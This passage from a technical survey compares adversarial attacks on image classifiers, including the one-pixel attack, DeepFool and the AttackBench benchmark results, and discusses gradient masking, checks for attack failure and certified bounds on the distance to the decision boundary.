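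These results do not show whether a cap increases the ℓ1 distance. In the example with rates 4, 3 and 1, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation has length 0.5 without a cap, 0.533 with a cap of 0.4 and 0.75 with a cap of 0.25. An attack with a budget of 0.8 would succeed in all three cases, even though the cap of 0.25 increases the distance by half. The main results could fail to reveal such an increase because they use the larger of two budgets for each dataset, at which most uncapped attacks already succeeded on about 90% of pictures or more.

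The uncapped attacks were also sometimes weaker than they could have been. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many that would have worked. Keeping 95% of its success rate is therefore easier than keeping 95% of the highest rate possible.

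Results were less consistent on two networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. APGD fell below the 95% standard with every cap on both networks. SLIDE met the standard with a cap of 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 network and 4/255 on the ImageNet one, but its ImageNet figure is based on only about 44 successful attacks. APGD's result fits the CornerSearch tests, in which ℓ∞ training gave little protection against a few large changes.

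## Is a one-pixel change smaller than a DeepFool change?

A one-pixel change is smaller than a DeepFool change if we count the pixels changed, since DeepFool changes nearly all of them. The DeepFool change is usually smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The answer for ℓ1 is less obvious, because one large change and thousands of tiny ones can add up to similar totals.

### The ratio for a linear classifier

Suppose the logit gap is linear, with value g at the picture and weights w_1 to w_n. DeepFool's step then has the ℓ2 length g/‖w‖₂. An attack that changes only entry i has to move it by g/|w_i|, so the best single entry is the one with the largest weight. The one-entry change is longer than DeepFool's by the factor

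R = ‖w‖₂ / max|w_i|.

The square of ‖w‖₂ is a sum of n squares, none larger than the largest squared weight, so R lies between 1 and √n. R is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and √n if all the weights have the same magnitude. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so R can be as high as 55. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the largest is about 3.7 standard deviations from zero and R is about 15.

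The one-pixel attack can change all three colour values of its pixel, which helps a little. Applying the same argument to pixels instead of entries gives an upper limit equal to the square root of the number of pixels. For a square picture, this is the side length, which is 32 for CIFAR-10 and 224 for a typical ImageNet network.

In ℓ∞ the one-entry change is R² times as large, and R² can be as much as 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. In ℓ1 the one-entry change is the smallest perturbation possible, and DeepFool's ℓ2 step can at best equal it. The earlier example with a gap of 2 and weights of 4, 3 and 1 shows all of this with an R of 1.27.

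| Perturbation | Entries changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry only: (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepFool: (0.308, 0.231, 0.077) | 3 | 0.615 | 0.392 | 0.308 |

### When one pixel is not enough

These formulas ignore the valid pixel range, which matters much more for the one-pixel attack than for DeepFool. If a CIFAR-10 picture is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.15 from a flat boundary and all the weights have the same size, a single entry would have to change by 0.15 × 55 = 8.3 to reach the boundary, but it can change by at most 1. A whole pixel would need a change of length 4.8, but even a change from black to white has a length of only √3, or 1.73, so no one-pixel solution exists for this picture.

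One pixel can change the classification only if its weights are unusually large. At the same distance of 0.15, a pixel that can change by the full range in all three colours needs weights averaging at least 2.8 times the root-mean-square weight of the whole picture. A mid-grey pixel can change by only half the range, so it needs weights twice as large.

DeepFool can change any pixel, so the limits on pixel values are not a comparable problem for it. An ℓ2 length of 0.15 spread evenly over 3,072 entries is a change of 0.0027 per entry, and only entries that are almost pure black or white are that close to a limit. DeepFool can also make up for blocked entries by changing other pixels more, which the one-pixel attack cannot do. If the limits blocked half the entries in the equal-weight example, the rest would each have to change twice as much, but the total ℓ2 length would grow only by a factor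 of √2, or 41%.

An experiment from the year before the one-pixel attack shows how much the range of allowed colours matters. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) picked pixels at random and set each colour value to +p or −p, keeping its original sign (their pixel values are normalised, so they can be negative). They let p go far outside the valid range. At p = 100, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures changed the label on their own. Su and colleagues used only valid colours on networks of the same two types, and their search found a successful pixel in only about a third of ordinary pictures. The networks were not identical, but the difference is so large that the limit on colours must explain much of it.

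Changing random pixels succeeded less often on MNIST and on STL-10, whose photographs are 96 × 96 pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest two explanations: most MNIST pixels are unimportant background, and one pixel matters less in a larger picture. The second explanation agrees with the linear case, where the upper limit on the ratio grows with the side length.

### Measured lengths

Su and colleagues do not report ℓ2 lengths, but we can bound them using the average colour change. In their successful attacks on AllConv, the pixel's three colour values changed by an average of 123 levels out of 255, or 0.482 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all three values change equally, the ℓ2 length is √3 × 0.482 = 0.84. Unequal changes with the same average make it longer, so the average length is at least 0.84. It is at most √(3 × 0.482) = 1.20, because no value can change by more than 1. For the other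 two CIFAR-10 networks, the lower bounds are 0.90 and 0.98.

DeepFool's median perturbation length on another CIFAR-10 network was 0.15 in the comparison of SuperDeepFool variants. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for that table, but it is almost certainly 0 to 1, because they clip pictures to this range in a later comparison and because a length of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 255 would be less than one-sixth of a colour level.

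The next table compares the two attacks on all four measures. The DeepFool values for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are estimates that assume normally distributed changes with an ℓ2 length of 0.15.

| Measure | One-pixel attack, average | DeepFool, median or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 1 | nearly all 1,024 |
| ℓ1 | 1.45 | about 6.6 |
| ℓ2 | 0.84 to 1.20 | 0.15 |
| ℓ∞ | at least 0.48 | about 0.01 |

Only the orders of magnitude are comparable, because the networks differ, one column contains averages while the other is based on a median, and the one-pixel figures come from the Kaggle pictures, some of which were blurred or damaged. In ℓ2, one-pixel changes have lengths of around 1 and DeepFool changes of around 0.1, but the exact ratio of 5.6 between 0.84 and 0.15 is not meaningful.

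The ratio could be higher or lower if both attacks were measured on the same pictures. The one-pixel average covers only pictures for which changing one pixel fooled the classifier. These probably lie closer to the boundary than most, so DeepFool would need a smaller change than usual for them. But the one-pixel search did not minimise the colour change, so a fainter change to the same pixel might often have worked.

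### What do success rates compare?

Su and colleagues also set their attack beside two others in a table of success rates. One is the fast gradient sign method. The other is a local search attack from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2017), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, which keeps pixel values valid but changes more than one pixel. Local search means trying small variations on the current solution and keeping the best. The attack works like this:

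1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Change each of them in turn, run the network, and record the probability of the true class.
3. Select the five pixels whose changes lowered this probability most, and multiply their current colour values by a fixed factor. A value that would leave the valid range at one end re-enters it at the other.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the pixels in small squares around those five, for up to 150 rounds.

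The attack can therefore change as many as 750 pixels, though its successful perturbations on these CIFAR-10 networks changed only 30 to 33 on average.

The published rates can't be compared directly, because the one-pixel attack's rate covers only pictures that the network had classified correctly. The rate for each of the other two attacks is the network's error rate on the whole test set after the attack, which includes the 16.5% or 19.8% of pictures that the network already got wrong. The table below excludes those pictures, assuming that the network still got them wrong after the attack.

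| Attack | Pixels it may change | Network in Network: published | Network in Network: corrected | VGG: published | VGG: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 1 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Local search | 750 | 97.9% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Fast gradient sign method | all 1,024 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 90.9% | 88.7% |

The correction hardly matters here. A larger problem is that each attack had a different limit, so rates of 35% with one pixel and 98% with up to 750 do not show which search is better. We could compare the searches by giving both the same number of pixels, but that number would have to be at least five, because the local search changes five pixels in every round. At most, the two rates are rough estimates of two points on an ℓ0 robustness curve. The rate for the fast gradient sign method belongs on a different curve, for ℓ∞.

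The rates also don't measure the size of the changes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan write that their local search attack adds less noise per picture than the fast gradient sign method, which is true of the average change per entry. On Network in Network, that average is 0.04 for the local search and 0.20 for the fast gradient sign method, in normalised pixel units. But the local search changes only about 100 entries, by about 1.2 each on average. Its ℓ2 length is therefore at least about 12, compared with 11 for the fast gradient sign method. So the local search perturbation is five times smaller in ℓ1, about as long or longer in ℓ2, and at least six times larger in ℓ∞.

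Finally, the rates depend on which networks the table includes. These two had no batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales a network's internal values during training. On versions with it, the fast gradient sign method raised the error rate of Network in Network to only 70.7% and never fooled VGG. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that batch normalisation makes networks somewhat more resilient. However, their local search still pushed the error rates of both CIFAR-10 networks above 97%, so there were adversarial pictures that the fast gradient sign method had failed to find.

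### Are fewer changed pixels harder to see?

Su and colleagues propose the one-pixel attack partly because it could hide a perturbation from people. They note that no earlier attack could guarantee an invisible change, and they suggest changing as few pixels as possible. For contrast, they show pictures in which JSMA changed about 4% of the pixels, and say people can easily notice such changes.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) shows SparseFool perturbations at several levels of sparsity. The sparsest are imperceptible or easy to ignore, and perturbations become more visible as more pixels are changed. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found that at the smallest setting in their one-pixel experiment, p = 1, people often could not tell the altered picture from the original, though the changed pixel was sometimes visible.

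These examples mostly compare a few conspicuous pixels with many conspicuous pixels, but DeepFool changes many pixels only slightly. Spread evenly, its change of length 0.15 would alter every entry by about 0.7 of a colour level, and few people would notice a difference of even one level on an ordinary screen. The one-pixel attack changes its pixel by more than 100 levels per colour, and a single bright pixel in a dark area is easy to spot.

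Su and colleagues later qualified their claim in their 2018 paper, where they write that a one-pixel change can be hard to hide because the whole change falls on one pixel. They argue that changing five pixels by smaller amounts can look as good or better, and show examples in which few or none of the five are noticeable.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* describes sparse perturbations as often clearly visible. Its examples suggest that visibility depends on the surroundings as well as the number of changed pixels, since a changed pixel along a horizontal or vertical edge can stand out even if its colour resembles that of some neighbours.

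Cinà and colleagues also find ℓ0 perturbations clearly visible, but do not consider this a flaw. They say the purpose is to find out whether changing a few input values can fool a model, and they call it a common misconception that such perturbations are meant to be invisible.

Both sides' visual judgements come from researchers looking at example pictures, not from controlled tests with viewers. Such a test could show people an original and an altered picture side by side and ask which one had changed, using the same pictures and display size for sparse and dense attacks. Display size matters because one pixel covers about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 picture but a fifty-thousandth of a typical ImageNet one. Judging by the sizes of the changes alone, DeepFool's perturbation is probably harder to see than a typical one-pixel change, even though it alters about a thousand times as many pixels.

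## Which attacks come closest under the same budget, and when do they mislead?

The distances reported so far come from papers that used different networks, pictures and amounts of computation, so they rarely show which attack gets closest to the boundary. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, runs attacks on the same networks and pictures, with at most 2,000 queries per picture. It covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, since most attacks exist both in their inventors' code and in one or more of six software libraries.

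### How AttackBench runs the attacks

The benchmark has five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including one undefended network for each dataset. Cinà and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, and counted any change of label as a success. They kept each attack's default settings unless the attack needed far more than 2,000 queries, as C&W does.

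AttackBench wraps each network in a program that counts the forward and backward passes for each picture. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper gives the attack the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running without an error but can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the run, because some attacks return only their last point, which may be worse than an earlier one.

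For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench adds a search for the smallest perturbation budget that works. In ℓ2, it starts with a budget of 1 and doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that works, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between them. The search's ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each run gets about 100 steps.

### The optimality score

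For each picture, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found, the empirical best distance. Together these distances give a robustness curve that no single attack in the pool can beat. Let ρ be the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the budget at which this best curve reaches zero. An attack's optimality score on that network is

(ρ × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ × ε₀ − area under the best curve),

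with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The score is 1 if the attack finds the best distance for every picture, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

Here are the distances that two invented attacks find for five pictures. The network already gets the first picture wrong.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
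| Attack A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Best | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The accuracy ρ is 0.8 and ε₀ is 0.5, so ρ × ε₀ is 0.4. The area under a curve up to 0.5 equals the average distance, with any distance above 0.5 counted as 0.5. The areas are 0.26 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.24 for the best curve. Subtracting each from 0.4 leaves 0.14, 0.12 and 0.16, so attack A scores 0.14/0.16, or 87.5%, and attack B scores 0.12/0.16, or 75%.

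B would win on the usual measures, with a median distance of 0.2 against 0.3 for A and a mean of 0.30 against 0.34. A gets the better score because any distance above ε₀ counts the same as a complete failure, so how far A overshot on the fifth picture makes no difference.

The hardest picture also strongly affects the scores, because it sets ε₀. Suppose the best distance for the fifth picture were 2 and both attacks found it. A's score would rise to 98 and B's to 94, although neither attack did any better on the other four pictures. A score of 98 therefore doesn't mean that an attack's distances are within 2% of the best ones.

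### The leading attacks

Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by their average score over all networks for a dataset. These are the top three for each norm, using the best implementation of each attack:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 |
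| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

VFGA is a fast sparse attack. BIM repeats the fast gradient step with a small step size. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

Only ℓ0 has a clear winner. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the fifth-placed attack is just two points behind the first, so the exact order means little. DDN, from 2018, shares first place with much newer attacks. APGD also does well, although it was designed for fixed budgets.

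Almost all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step size, and most shrink their steps during the run.

Some high scores take much more computation than others. Among ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet, APGD beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took three times as long. VFGA was the fastest of the leading ℓ0 attacks, but on ImageNet it succeeded on only 64% of images.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently did best. Developers can add an attack to the benchmark's online leaderboard by submitting its distances, without rerunning the older attacks. The scores in this section date from May 2025, so later submissions may have changed the order.

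### Where DeepFool stands

In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average score is less than half of DDN's. The scores for the individual networks show where it falls furthest behind. The "calibrated" network was trained to be less confident on perturbed pictures, and the "provable" one was trained so that its robustness could be proved.

| Attack | No defence | Provable | Calibrated | Masked gradients | Adversarially trained | Average |
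|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| C&W | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| Fast gradient method | 45.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 38.2 |

AttackBench searches for the smallest fast gradient step that works on each picture. DeepFool's average score is only slightly higher than the fast gradient method's, largely because of one network that masks gradients. Without that network, the averages are 50 for DeepFool and 38 for the fast gradient method.

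FAB falls outside the top group because of the same network. Without it, FAB's average would be 94, close to DDN's 95. With only five networks, one unusual network can determine an attack's rank.

DeepFool's low score also reflects how little of the budget it uses. On the undefended network, the original code needed an average of 4 forward and 24 backward passes, while DDN used almost all of its 2,000 queries. DeepFool stops when the label changes, so a larger budget doesn't help it. The benchmark shows that other attacks get much closer with 2,000 queries, but it doesn't test which attack gets closest with 30.

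In ℓ∞, DeepFool's average on CIFAR-10 is 46.8, also far below the leaders' scores.

### The same attack in different libraries

The original DeepFool code and the version in Foolbox have nearly the same ℓ2 scores. The version in the ART library averages only 32.3. On the undefended network, it used all 2,000 queries and failed on 22% of the pictures, whereas Foolbox's version succeeded on all of them with about 160. The version in TorchAttacks crashes while processing a batch if a picture's label number equals the number of classes.

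Other attacks vary even more between libraries.

- **APGD in ℓ1, CIFAR-10:** the original code scores 90.9 and ART's version 26. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, so it runs out of queries before it can try smaller budgets.
- **APGD in ℓ2, ImageNet:** the original code scores 36.2 and the version in AdvLib 95.9. The original uses the cross-entropy loss. AdvLib's version divides the logit gap by another difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect.
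- **FMN in ℓ2, CIFAR-10:** AdvLib's version averages 90.8 and Foolbox's about 54.

These implementation differences are larger than most differences between good attacks. A poor implementation of a strong attack can give a worse measurement than a weaker attack.

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors but describe only three, all of which cause crashes. Besides the one in TorchAttacks' DeepFool, Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during its projection step, and the original code of the Brendel & Bethge attack crashes if any of its starting images is still classified correctly. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn that faulty evaluations may have inflated results in published papers.

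AttackBench's figures also need care. Its detailed ℓ2 results include a version of APGD from TorchAttacks that made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended network. Its reported success rate was 5.2%, exactly the share of pictures the network already got wrong. According to the formula, it should score 0, but the table gives it 66.2. The paper also reports 815 experiments, but its counts for the two datasets add up to 650. A mistake in how the benchmark scores failures could affect the scores of attacks that often fail, but it would hardly affect the leading attacks, which succeed on nearly every picture.

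### Combining attacks

None of the attacks in AttackBench scores 100, so each one misses some perturbations that others find. Scionis and colleagues therefore combine several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation any of them finds for each picture. They must decide how to divide a limited number of queries between the attacks.

Their greedy method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries where they raise the average optimality score most per query. Suppose the current combination scores 80. Giving attack A another 400 queries would raise the score to 88, and giving attack B another 100 would raise it to 83. B gets its queries first because it adds 0.03 points per query and A adds only 0.02, even though A adds more points in total.

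Scionis and colleagues used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. Each ensemble comes in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture, and each larger size extends the one before. Average scores on the two groups of networks differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks carries over well to new networks.

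An ensemble may leave out the best single attack. DDN shares first place in AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking on CIFAR-10, but the ℓ2 ensembles give it no queries. At 12,000 queries, the primal-dual attack PDGD gets about half of them and ALMA a quarter, even though ALMA averaged only 76 in AttackBench. An ensemble can use its other attacks on networks where one fails, so such failures matter less than whether an attack finds perturbations that the other attacks miss. ALMA was also especially strong on AttackBench's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and most of the networks in this study were trained similarly.

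The study's pool of attacks doesn't include DeepFool, SuperDeepFool or FAB. The study can't show whether DeepFool would add anything to an ensemble, although DeepFool's AttackBench scores make a large contribution unlikely.

#### The comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test, runs four attacks in turn: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with a loss based on logit differences, FAB, and Square, a black-box attack that makes random changes to square patches. Each attack runs only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed, so AutoAttack uses few queries on a weak network and many on a strong one. On the held-out networks, it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per picture.

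Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets for each network and joined the results with straight lines to get a robustness curve. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out networks. The last two columns count the networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack, average score | Ensemble, average score | Whole curve | AutoAttack's usual budget |
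|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 | 5 |

The ℓ2 result is the most convincing. Even with 4,000 queries, the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks over the whole curve, and on all 13 at the usual budget. On one ImageNet network, at an ℓ2 budget of 3, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble.

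In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly better than the ensembles at its usual perturbation budget, lowering accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points more. It uses all its queries at that one budget, while the ensembles are designed to do well across the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

The whole-curve scores also favour the ensembles because the best distances used as the reference come from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles. FAB and Square are outside that pool, so AutoAttack gets no credit for lowering the reference curve with perturbations that only those two attacks find. Some of the differences in score are small enough that they could come from drawing the curves as straight lines between ten points. The accuracies at the usual budget have neither problem, and they show a clear advantage for the ensembles only in ℓ2.

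AutoAttack usually needs far fewer than 12,000 queries to test a single budget. But a curve with ten points takes ten AutoAttack runs, whereas the ensemble produces the whole curve at once.

### Why do rankings of defences change with the budget?

The ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks in this study depends on the ℓ2 budget. At a budget of 0.5, the first still classifies 70.3% of pictures correctly and the second only 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second classifies more pictures correctly than the first. More of the second network's pictures lie close to the decision boundary, but the rest lie farther away than the first network's do.

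Adversarial training may encourage such differences. It usually uses perturbations up to one fixed size, so the network gains nothing from keeping the boundary farther away than that. The first network was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, and the second on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together.

Because of such crossings, most of the CIFAR-10 networks changed rank when Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

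To rank networks without choosing a budget, they divide the area under each network's curve by the area under an ideal curve. The ideal curve belongs to an imaginary network whose distance for each picture is the largest measured on any of the real networks. On this scale, the second network in the example is slightly ahead, with 60.4% against 59.5%.

The area under a complete robustness curve is the average distance, so a few pictures with very large distances can affect this ranking more than many small differences near the usual budget. Someone who cares only about faint perturbations might reasonably prefer the network that leads at a budget of 0.5.

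The choice of norm matters even more than the budget. The network that ranks first in ℓ∞, with 87.7%, reaches only 25.5% in ℓ1. A network trained on sparse perturbations ranks first in ℓ0, with 72.2%, but reaches only 13.5% in ℓ∞.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest saving queries by rejecting a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new network's curve. This works as a practical rule, but it doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is also only an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it more than the new network's.

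### How a weak attack makes a network look robust

The DeepFool paper contains an early example of a misleading measurement. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes over the data, using only pictures perturbed by DeepFool in one version and by the fast gradient sign method in the other. They then measured the networks' robustness with DeepFool.

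Training on DeepFool's pictures increased the average distance by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. Training on the fast gradient pictures sometimes reduced it. It also made the networks worse at classifying ordinary pictures:

| Network | Test error before | After DeepFool pictures | After fast gradient pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
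| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient perturbations were too large. To test this, they trained a network on DeepFool perturbations at one, two and three times their normal size, and the larger ones made it less robust. On MNIST, a magnified perturbation can turn a "1" into something that really looks like a "7", which the network is then trained to label as a "1".

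In the next experiment, they again trained Network in Network on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, with a learning rate 90% lower, and measured its robustness with both attacks after each pass. The fast gradient sign method showed a much larger improvement than DeepFool and failed to detect a drop in robustness after the first pass. This is probably because the network had learned to resist the particular fast gradient sign step, while remaining almost as vulnerable as before to perturbations in other directions.

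The same objection applies to the gains of 40% and 50%, which were measured with DeepFool on networks trained on DeepFool's own perturbations. Some of the gain could come from DeepFool getting worse at finding the boundary, as it did when Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added max-pooling. A fairer test would use several attacks that were not used in training.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also make an attack fail without moving the boundary much. The AttackBench network that masks gradients uses a "k-winners-take-all" rule, in which a layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which outputs are kept and make the logits jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the logits even a short distance away.

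Foolbox's version of DeepFool changed the label of every picture on this network but scored only 0.9, because most of the adversarial pictures it found were so far from the originals that they counted as failures. APGD scored 95.8 on the same network, so much closer adversarial pictures existed. DeepFool and FAB both scored about 1, probably because they step to a plane that they calculate from the gradient at one point. Attacks that take many small steps depend less on any single gradient.

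A 100% success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack measures robustness accurately. If DeepFool had been the only attack used, this network would have looked extremely robust.

#### Six checks for a failing attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes six ways gradient-based attacks go wrong and provides an automatic check for each.

| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
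|---|---|---|
| Part of the network has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Pretend during the backward pass that this part leaves its input unchanged |
| The gradient is random or noisy | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, very close to the picture | Average the loss over many random variations |
| The attack's code returns the wrong point | The last point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best point |
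| The attack stops too early | The best loss is still falling in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The result fools a simplified copy but not the real network | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack is stuck in a flat region | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

For the noise check, Pintor and colleagues compute the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the picture. If the loss is 2.0 at the picture and differs from that by 0.3 on average at the random points, the variation is 15%, and the check raises an alarm.

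One way to check whether an attack stopped too early is to compare its recent improvement with its total improvement. Suppose the best loss falls from 10 to 2 over the whole run, and from 2.4 to 2 in the last ten steps. The recent improvement is 0.4 out of 8, or 5%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack should continue.

They recommend checking for missing and noisy gradients on a small sample of pictures before the attack, because an attack with useless gradients wastes time. The next three checks in the table apply after the run. If none of them finds a problem and the attack still fails, the last step is to run it with no limit on the perturbation, since an attack should always be able to succeed under that condition.

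These problems are common. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in four widely used libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the network. Two published evaluations had used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Researchers testing a defence that compresses pictures with JPEG attacked the network without the compression. Thirteen defences that appeared after experts had published guidelines for such tests were still weaker than their developers claimed.

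Most of the checks are meant to detect attacks that fail, so they can miss a minimum-norm attack that succeeds with a larger perturbation than necessary. For example, DeepFool's final points did fool the k-winners-take-all network, and the attack had no limit on the perturbation. The noise check might flag this case, but otherwise only a comparison with other attacks reveals the problem. Pintor and colleagues warn that a test without alarms doesn't show that a stronger attack would fail.

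### How good is the best attack in the pool?

AttackBench and the ensemble study both score each attack against the smallest perturbation that any attack in their pool found. If every attack in the pool misses a closer adversarial picture, the scores don't show it.

In the example with attacks A and B, suppose a new attack finds a distance of 0.1 for the third picture, down from the previous best of 0.2. A's score then falls from 87.5 to 78, although A hasn't changed. Its old score was too high because no attack had yet found the smaller distance. The ensembles' averages of 98.9 to 99.6 could fall in the same way. They also aren't comparable with AttackBench's scores, because the two studies use different pools and networks.

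A larger pool makes such surprises less likely, but only if its attacks have different weaknesses. Both pools contain only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their ensembles unreliable against defences that mask gradients, and suggest adding black-box attacks. The success of the black-box attack Sparse-RS against its gradient-based rivals supports that suggestion.

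For most adversarially trained networks in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, several rather different attacks now reach nearly the same curve. This makes a large shared error less plausible, but ruling one out requires a proof that no smaller adversarial perturbation exists.

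## How can the true distance to the boundary be bounded or proved?

A successful attack proves that the distance to the boundary is at most the length of its perturbation. A certified lower bound proves that no perturbation below some length changes the label. The true distance lies between the two, and exact verification can narrow that interval to almost zero.

Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 2 on an image, and the gap has been proved to change by at most 8 per unit of ℓ2 distance, which makes 8 a Lipschitz constant of the gap. A perturbation of length d can then reduce the gap by at most 8d, so no perturbation shorter than 2/8 = 0.25 can change the predicted class. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.4, the true distance to the boundary is between 0.25 and 0.4.

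With more than two classes, each rival has its own gap and its own constant, and the smallest of the resulting bounds applies.

### Lower bounds from the steepest slope

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, defines the Lipschitz constant of a function as the largest dual norm of its gradient at any point. The certificate therefore resembles DeepFool's formula, except that it divides the gap by this largest norm instead of the norm at the current point. If the gap is 2 and the gradient has length 5 at the picture, DeepFool estimates a distance of 2/5 = 0.4. The certificate guarantees only 2/8 = 0.25, because the gradient's length might be 8 somewhere on the way.

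The constant only has to hold near the picture. If someone has proved it within a radius R, the bound is the smaller of 2/8 and R. A smaller ball usually has a smaller constant, but the proof can't guarantee a distance greater than the ball's radius.

A simple way to prove an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. This bound is valid but often far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

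A proved constant also lets a grid search bound the true distance. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) covers the region around a picture with a grid and looks for the nearest grid point with a different label. If the cells have size 0.05, every picture in the region is within 0.025 of a grid point, so with a constant of 8 the gap can change by at most 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 between them. If the gap at every grid point is at least 0.2, every picture has the same label as the grid point nearest to it, and the search overestimates the distance by at most 0.025. An answer of 0.4 then means a true distance between 0.375 and 0.4. The search is difficult because there are so many grid points, 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST picture even with only two values per pixel.

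### CLEVER: an estimated lower bound

Proving a useful constant for a large network is hard, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) estimates it instead. Its score, CLEVER, works as follows for each rival class:

1. Draw random points in a ball of radius R around the picture and compute the gradient norm of the logit gap at each.
2. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest norms in the samples. Extreme value theory allows only three families of distributions for such maxima, and this one has an upper limit.
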